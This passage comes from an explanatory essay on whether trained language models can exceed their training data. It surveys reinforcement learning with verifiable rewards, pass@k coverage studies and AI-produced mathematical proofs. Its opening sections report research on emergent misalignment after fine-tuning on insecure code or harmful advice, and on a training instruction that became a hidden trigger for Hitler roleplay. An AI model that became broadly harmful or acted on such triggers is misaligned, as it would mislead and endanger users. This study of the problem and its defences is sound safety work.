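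They also rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content, turning bad medical advice into computer code, for example, and insecure code into programming advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A general trait of harmfulness should depend on what the answers say, so the drop is hard to explain unless the format affects how strongly the model learns the trait or where the trait shows up.

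Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. Harmfulness fell with distance in all four fine-tuned models they compared, but it had no consistent relation to distance when they instructed models to be evil. This is evidence against a complete change of character, but the model could still have a persona that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

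### Weak and late effects

Many models hardly show emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with insecure code in both runs. Three others did so in one run. The apparent size threshold may be specific to these tests, since Li and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also found it in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at a low rate but on a broad range of subjects.

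The comparison with secure code matters because any further fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers people posted on a website. Even the highest-rated answers caused some misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more.

Timing is harder for the two-parameter account to explain. In the example, a and b grow together, so unrelated answers should change from the first step. But in the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before any significant change appeared elsewhere. Perhaps a small shift is enough to change the code, while answers to open questions change visibly only after a larger one. Schreiber and Goldstein instead attribute the misalignment to training that continues after the model has learned the task.

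### Preventing the spread

If this explanation is right, stopping training earlier should reduce misalignment. In five of the seven runs, a version saved during training had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions were not available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

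Training on good data can also reverse the change. OpenAI reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misalignment to 0% on its test by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues tried the same with up to 10,000 ordinary conversations, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls *inoculation prompting* the leading defence. Developers add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it when people use the model. Like the teaching request in the original control, the instruction lets the model fit the examples without becoming more harmful in general.

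An instruction used in training can become a trigger for the trained behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler dataset with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler without the instruction. With the instruction, it did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. The model even gave the name in a substantial share of answers when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

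*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, 17% of answers on other subjects were misaligned, compared with 41% without the extra stage. Inoculation prompting did about as well on those subjects and better on the risky advice itself.

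## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model lacks

Unlike fine-tuning on insecure code, which gives a model text to imitate, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) gives it only problems and a program that checks answers. The model writes its own attempts, the program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Nobody has to write a solution first, so in principle the model could find one that its data doesn't contain. RLVR is therefore the most direct test of the claim that a trained model can't find anything better than its data.

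The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) sets out, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt i gets an *advantage* of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The training step makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each wrong one about −0.4. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one.

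Many versions also include preference training's penalty for moving away from the base model. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the ideal result multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), or about 22,000, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. Correct answers with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 would therefore rise to 69%. The objective doesn't confine a model to what it already does well, but the model still has to produce a correct answer before the program can reward it.

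### When every attempt fails

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts then has a 0.6% chance (1 − 0.9999⁶⁴) of containing at least one success. In the other 99.4% of groups, every reward is 0 and therefore equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the training step. Even if training returns to the problem 100 times, the chance of seeing a success is only 47%.

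If a training text contains an answer to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, the loss on that answer is high, and the first training step on it makes it more probable. Under RLVR, the same answer has no influence until the model writes it, so its influence depends on how often it occurs in the model's own output rather than in the training data.

One response is to give rare successes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning follows the slope of p, the probability of success, whereas training on text follows the slope of log p. The second slope is the first divided by p, so at p = 1/10,000 it is 10,000 times as steep. The paper's method, MaxRL, approximates the slope of log p by averaging over only the successful attempts. When one attempt in 64 succeeds, its gradient gets a weight of 1/64 in the simplest form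 of reinforcement learning, about 1/8 in GRPO and nearly 1 in MaxRL. The paper reports that MaxRL used repeated attempts at mathematical problems up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO. But when all 64 attempts fail, MaxRL has no gradient either.

### Problems gained and lost

Researchers measure a model's capability with *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues made this measure central to the debate in 2025. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports their finding that models trained with RLVR did much better than their base models on one attempt, but that the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach and adds few new ones.

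Training can raise accuracy while reducing coverage. Suppose a base model solves half of the problems in a test on 20% of its attempts and the other half on 5%. On average, it solves 12.5% of the problems with one attempt at each and 98% with 64. If training changes the two success rates to 90% and 0.1%, the model solves 45% with one attempt and 53% with 64.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, looked for this pattern problem by problem. A standard language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so they use *empirical support*, the set of problems a model answers correctly at least once in a stated number of attempts. They mostly allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. They mainly studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with RLVR for an unusually long time. The table gives problem counts for version 2 of ProRL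 and some of the other models.

| Model after RLVR | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (maths only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model compared. If the base and trained models were equally good, chance would produce about as many losses as gains, so it can't explain 175 losses and 48 gains. But the ratio is partly due to the base model having solved 2,563 of the problems and failed on 841, which left more to lose than to gain. Training lost 7% of the first group and gained 6% of the second. That 6% is a real gain, because the base model had failed at least a thousand attempts at each of the 841 problems.

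Much of the improvement came on problems that both models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, where neighbouring points of a network must get different colours, ProRL was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL was right 28% of the time on one attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% of the problems and ProRL 30%.

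In a study by Wu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning preserved coverage, the share of problems a model solves within many attempts, better than reinforcement learning did. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one collection of mathematical problems, either to imitate written solutions or with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, one of six tests, the DAPO model did better than the fine-tuned model on a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but within 256 attempts it solved only 55.2% of the problems, compared with 63.2% for the base model and 66.9% for the fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning kept or raised coverage on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. This is probably partly because a written solution provides a gradient even on a problem that the model never solves by itself.

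### What pass@k can and cannot show

A model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. After n failures in a row, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 1 in 1,400 after 4,096 attempts. A problem counted as "lost" after reinforcement learning has become harder to solve by sampling, and the base model may have needed only slightly more attempts to solve one counted as "gained".

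With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that several of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Picking numbers at random would produce the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and almost certainly within 8,192. On the 2024 competition, ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, against 83.3% for the first version of ProRL. Some of the base model's lead may come from luck, because training had made ProRL's final answers much more alike, and a model that guesses more varied answers has more chances to be right by accident. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes matter over so many attempts, and Yue and colleagues checked a sample of the base model's successful reasoning for this reason. Programming problems are less affected,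 since a random program seldom passes a set of tests.

Which k matters depends on the user. Someone who can't check the answers needs the first one to be right, so for them the rise from 12% to 96% in graph colouring is close to the model gaining a new ability. The base model may be the better choice for a user who can sample many answers and check them automatically.

### A few changed decisions

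*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares RLVR with a sampling method that directly sharpens the base model's existing preferences, which should work as well if sharpening is all RLVR does. On 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, RLVR raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampling method, which favoured whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, brought no consistent gain over picking the most probable token at each step.

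They then let the base model write the responses, but wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, they used the trained model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did under this procedure, gave an accuracy of 13.2%. So the improvement came from a small number of choices, although each one also changes everything the base model writes afterwards.

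The mixed procedure solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It is therefore possible to get RLVR's accuracy while losing less coverage. The comparison counts attempts, not computing time, and the mixed procedure has to run both models at every token.

### The cost of an answer outside the support

A theorem puts a number on the obstacle. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, assume that each problem has one correct answer, a sequence of N tokens with k options for each. If the base model gives that answer a probability of α, a simple form of reinforcement learning can raise it to 1 − ε with a number of scored attempts of the order of

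(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

apart from logarithms. Here γ measures how clearly the correct token stands out from the alternatives at each position. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes 10,000 to the first term, which is expensive but feasible. A model that guesses every token at random has an α of k^(−N), and the cost then grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this if it scores only complete answers.

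A lock with 20 two-way switches shows why. It has 1,048,576 possible settings, and someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If a light comes on whenever a switch is right, they need to flip at most 20 switches. *Process rewards*, which score each token as the model writes it, work like the light. With them, the bound in the theorem grows in proportion to N.

The proof covers models in which training changes only a final linear layer, and its exponential bound applies to the worst case. Few real base models do as badly as random guessing over a whole answer. Training on easier problems may also make success on harder ones more likely, raising α before the model has ever solved them.

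### Where the missing signal came from

ProRL's developers argued that long training expands what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's gains on puzzles where the base model had done poorly. Wu and colleagues' measurements partly support this, because on three kinds of puzzle ProRL kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts they tried. ProRL's developers used no outside solutions in training. They relied on a long run and on measures to keep the model's attempts varied, such as periodically resetting the reference model used in the penalty. This presumably gave rare successes more chances to occur.

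Sun and colleagues created a cleaner test called DELTA, a collection of programming problems generated from templates. One family comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model can have seen solutions in that language. In a typical problem, the model must build a factory that accepts every tape containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

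GRPO made no progress when only complete solutions were rewarded. The researchers therefore started by rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed. This improved the programs for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with hardly any complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The trained model solved every test problem.

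Partial credit supplied the missing signal, and the large number of attempts made it likely that some would succeed. With 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, 450 steps include 345,600 attempts. If only one in 10,000 succeeded, the model would still have about 35 successes to learn from. DELTA is strong evidence that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that were out of its practical reach, given a reward that distinguishes better failures from worse ones. What the models learned also carried over to harder problems of the same kind and to new combinations of practised skills, but it carried over poorly to problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

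Outside help during the attempts can also provide signal. *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to review each attempt up to four times as the first model writes it. When the second model finds a mistake, it deletes the faulty part, writes a short correction and lets the first model continue. If the first model gives every token it needs a probability of at least 1%, two well-placed corrections can let it reach an answer up to 10,000 times less probable than those it would normally find. Chen and colleagues stop the corrections after an initial phase, because wrong or needless ones do more harm as the model improves. With models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method beat the best alternative by up to 9.44 percentage points.

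*KARL* (2026), a Databricks project, trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching collections of documents. An AI agent explored the documents and wrote the training questions and answers. Training on two kinds of search task also improved results on four others, which is good evidence that a search skill can transfer to new tasks. The model got information through the search tool, so it didn't need to have the facts stored in its parameters. Higher scores alone don't show whether the base model could have matched them with many more attempts.

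RLVR may extend a model's abilities most easily on long tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained agents that act over many turns, for example by running code and reading the result. The trained models continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew, unlike the models that Yue and colleagues studied.

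The trained models' individual actions were no better on average than the base models'. In the same situation, the trained model chose the better action 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. Its advantage was in recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model went on to succeed in the programming task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. Each action in a successful sequence was fairly probable under the base model, but the whole sequence was improbable. If training doubles the probability of each of 20 actions, the sequence becomes about a million times more probable. The trained model's advantage shrank or even reversed when the number of turns was tightly limited.

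### Known parts and reachable solutions

Qu proposes that the two sides have mostly studied models in different states. In the first, the model already produces complete solutions now and then, and RLVR makes them more frequent. In the second, the model has learned all the parts of a solution but hardly ever combines them. In the third, it lacks some of the parts. The second state is the most interesting because a success there would be a new combination, not just an old answer produced more often. According to Qu, Yuan and colleagues reported such successes in 2025. Their models first learned two functions separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one function to the result of the other.

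Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. The test problems required two to four operations, including both kinds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt before and after the same reinforcement learning.

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
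|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

In the second row, all three models performed each individual operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third had been trained on a hundred examples of combined operations, which produced a few successes that reinforcement learning could build on.

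Gemma is the exception. It had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for training to start from. A model can therefore score zero on a test and still have a solution that training will find.

The other half of the proposal has weaker support. Some models practised the first operation by itself but saw the second only in 300 examples that combined the two. They then improved through reinforcement learning, although they still failed almost every time when asked to perform the second operation by itself. Testing parts in isolation can therefore miss a part that the model uses in context. Qu concedes that measuring the parts has not yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions does not.

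The choice of training problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on single skills hardly helped with problems that chain those skills together, while training on the chained problems improved both the chains and the single skills.

### Formulas that a model never uses

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, tested the limit on real physics. Many formulas hold only under certain conditions. For example, the warming effect of a small rise in carbon dioxide is proportional to the rise, but applying that rule to a doubling gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71. The researchers collected 70 such cases for training and recorded how often each base model solved them before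 training.

Qwen3-8B never solved 14 cases in 1,280 attempts, and 13 of them remained unsolved after every version of reinforcement learning that started directly from the base model. Qwen3.5-9B had five such cases and learned to solve two. In total, the models learned to solve 3 of these 19 cases through reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-8B's early success rate predicted what it would learn. It learned 6 of the 32 cases it had solved on fewer than 0.5% of attempts, and all 10 of those it had solved on more than 10%. Training used groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, only 4% of such groups contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 57% at a success rate of 10%. The researchers also continued training on eight unlearned cases for 200 steps, sampling each problem about ten times as often. The model learned none of them, and for seven of the eight, none of roughly 8,500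 attempts earned a reward.

Reinforcement learning succeeded on some of these cases once the model had been trained on worked examples. Ran and colleagues took 17 cases that reinforcement learning had failed to repair and randomly assigned each of them 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples for a short round of supervised training. They did this twice and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The model learned the case in 16 of 26 trials with examples and in none of the 8 without. With a single example, accuracy was 3.3% after the supervised round, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. A smaller repetition with another model found an effect in the same direction, but the result was too imprecise to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

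The base model had written these examples itself with the correct formula in its prompt, so it could use the formula but almost never came up with it on its own. In a further experiment, a copy of the model that had the formula in its prompt guided the original token by token. Accuracy on seven never-solved cases rose from 0% to 71%, but stayed at 0% when the copy had the formula for a different case. Ran and colleagues can't tell whether the right formula was missing from the model's parameters or only hard to retrieve.

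The models trained in these experiments are small. The comparisons of coverage stop at 14 billion parameters, and most of the other training experiments used models with between 1 and 9 billion. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Ran and colleagues tested but did not train, has 284 billion. On 46 textbook problems in which the standard method fails, the trained Qwen3.5-9B scored 54.9%, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash without written reasoning. Frontier models that reasoned before answering scored 97–99%. A stronger base model occasionally solves harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce, so the zero-reward obstacle should appear only at a higher level of difficulty. Finding that level would require training a frontier model on problems it had already failed thousands of times, and none of these experiments did that.

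## What new mathematical and scientific results show

Open research problems test a model differently from these exercises because its training data should not contain the answers. A company that announces a discovery by its AI system may be claiming that the result was in no training document, that the method was new, or that the system found the result by optimisation rather than through human steering or a lucky guess. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

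GPT-5 found published solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom had listed as open on his website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution.

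Information can also reach a model through its users. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the case is weak evidence of what Claude can find without such help.

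To refute the claim that a trained model can't find anything better than its data, a result must be correct, must not appear in the data, and must be the system's own work. The method used to find it can be old.

### Learning without human games

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its neural network gave each legal move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search program used these numbers to look ahead through hundreds of continuations, and usually produced better move probabilities than the network's. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's probabilities more closely and better predict the result of the game.

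Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it wins and raises the probability to 60%. Training with cross-entropy then moves the network's probability from 2% towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better network. Training still pulls the network's outputs towards the data, but the search keeps producing data that is better than those outputs. During training, AlphaZero also added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tried moves the network had rated as very unlikely.

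In 2018, David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6. Its training data contained no human games, so it can't have become strong by copying human players. However, the exact rules of chess let a program generate unlimited games and score each one without error, and most sciences have nothing comparable.

### Search with a checker

Some mathematical problems do have such a check. It is hard to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible, but a program can easily check whether the circles overlap and add up the radii. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses checks like this in a loop:

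1. A language model receives earlier programs that construct solutions and proposes changes to their code.
2. A fixed scoring program runs each new version and measures the result.
3. The system keeps the most promising versions.
4. Those versions go into the next prompts, and the loop repeats.

The language model's parameters stay fixed, so the improvement comes from selection and new prompts. Other systems, such as PatternBoost, retrain the model between rounds. PatternBoost trains a small transformer on the best solutions so far, samples new ones, improves them with small local adjustments and trains again (Bérczi, Hashemi and Klüver, 2026, *Flow-Based Extremal Mathematical Structure Discovery*).

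Retraining on good solutions can make a rare solution common, but only if its probability starts above zero. If q(x) is the probability of solution x in the training data and w(x) is the weight given to its score, the ideal retrained model produces x with a probability proportional to w(x)q(x). After n rounds with the same weights, the probability is proportional to w(x)ⁿq(x). Suppose a model produces two types of arrangement about half the time each and a third, better type once in a million, with weights of 1, 2 and 10. After nine rounds, the third type makes up about 80% of the output. If its probability had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero whatever its weight. In practice, a probability of one in a million is almost as bad as zero because, as with RLVR, training can't reinforce a solution that never appears in the samples.

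Bérczi and colleagues therefore added deliberate perturbation to their own system, FlowBoost, whose network learns to turn random points into good arrangements. When the task is to pack spheres into a box, the system shifts the generated spheres to reduce overlaps and collisions with the walls, repairs whatever is still invalid, and scores the result. If the shift leads to a better arrangement that the network would almost never have produced, the next update can make that arrangement more likely. A penalty for moving away from the original network keeps the output from becoming the same arrangement every time.

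FlowBoost beat AlphaEvolve's packings of 26 and 32 circles, using a network with about 2 million parameters. It was also applied to the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. For 13 points, it raised that triangle's area from 0.025236 to 0.025727 in four rounds, close to the best known value. A packing that beats every published one can't be a copy of one of them. But the results aren't due to the network alone, because people designed the perturbation and a local search improves every arrangement the network produces.

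### Sixty-eight open problems

General language models have also solved open problems without a purpose-built search. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 Erdős problems that Bloom chose as important and difficult. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none.

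Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

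Luck is a poor explanation for the six successes in a row on problem 74. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the probability of such a run would be one in a million. In the studies of RLVR's coverage, by contrast, one success in thousands of attempts could be a lucky guess. The last two problems are less clear. All 172 attempts on the other 63 problems failed.

The answers were very probably not in the training data either. None of the 68 problems had a known solution in August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest published knowledge cut-off of any model tested by the end of October. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of papers dated up to 2022.

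The Lean requirement probably makes the scores understate discovery. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### What others have checked

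On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much theory.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

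OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

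Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the original problem and that the code proves it in the same way as the written paper. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution.

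The most famous of these problems is the Riemann Hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, and published 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code the next day and found all the steps valid. On 25 November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the code states the right problem. James Maynard of Oxford nevertheless put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%.

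AI systems have therefore very likely produced correct results that were in no training document, but it is harder to establish where the ideas behind them came from.

### Are these results recombinations?

Many mathematicians point out that the proofs rely on human techniques. The best result in OpenAI's October release concerns the Riemann hypothesis. All the zeros that matter must lie in a strip one unit wide, and the hypothesis puts them on its centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edges that narrows with height. The new proof shows that no zero lies to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Others have replicated the Lean check, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the argument.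 According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method called forcing, which Scientific American credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Alpöge and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved a related problem with a completely different method. The dispute matters for the third claim because a hint about which method works can eliminate most of the search.

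Both Levent Alpöge and Claude contributed to the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real one. The argument builds on Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, which uses a device called multiplicity that is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations whose length grows as the square root of the range of numbers considered. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admits that he isn't yet an expert on the parts it worked out. He works for the company that makes Claude, but this admission doesn't obviously flatter him or the model.

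Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). It does rest on them, but so do human proofs. Every proof is a combination of known logical steps at the finest level, so if any combination counts as recombination, all mathematics is recombination. The objection is only informative with some measure of how large the borrowed pieces are.

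Terence Tao of UCLA suggested a more useful standard in March 2026, before the proof existed. He said that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection combines known parts, but in a way that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. Howard thinks language models combine things well but can't extrapolate, so he could accept a proof of this kind without changing his view. It would still disprove the claim that language models can find nothing better than their data.

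### A test with a cut-off date

Researchers could test whether a model can go beyond recombination by training it only on text from before a known discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery. For example, they could ask a model trained on no text written after 1929 whether a consistent set of axioms can settle every question of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the answer is no, using a new device that turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. The researchers would also give the model problems from the same period that people later solved by combining published techniques. If the model solved many of those but never found anything like Gödel's device, that would support the recombination reading, whereas finding such a device repeatedly would cast serious doubt on it.

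A failure might only show that the model was weak, because far less text survives from before 1930 than from today. A success might come from modern text leaking into the training data, such as a modern introduction in a scanned old book. The wording of the question can also reveal that the answer is no, which Gödel's contemporaries didn't know.

Epoch AI's benchmark is a partial version of this test. The models are very unlikely to have seen the answers, given the benchmark's dates, but they could have learned every technique published before their training cut-off. Solving one of the 68 problems therefore can't show whether a model needed a new technique.

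Experts can avoid this problem by stating in advance which open problems lack the necessary techniques. The physicist Edward Witten has done so for Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, and in November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied, though it did not claim to understand the written proof fully. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed this half of the problem by the 1990s. He believes that no comparable groundwork exists for the other half, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".
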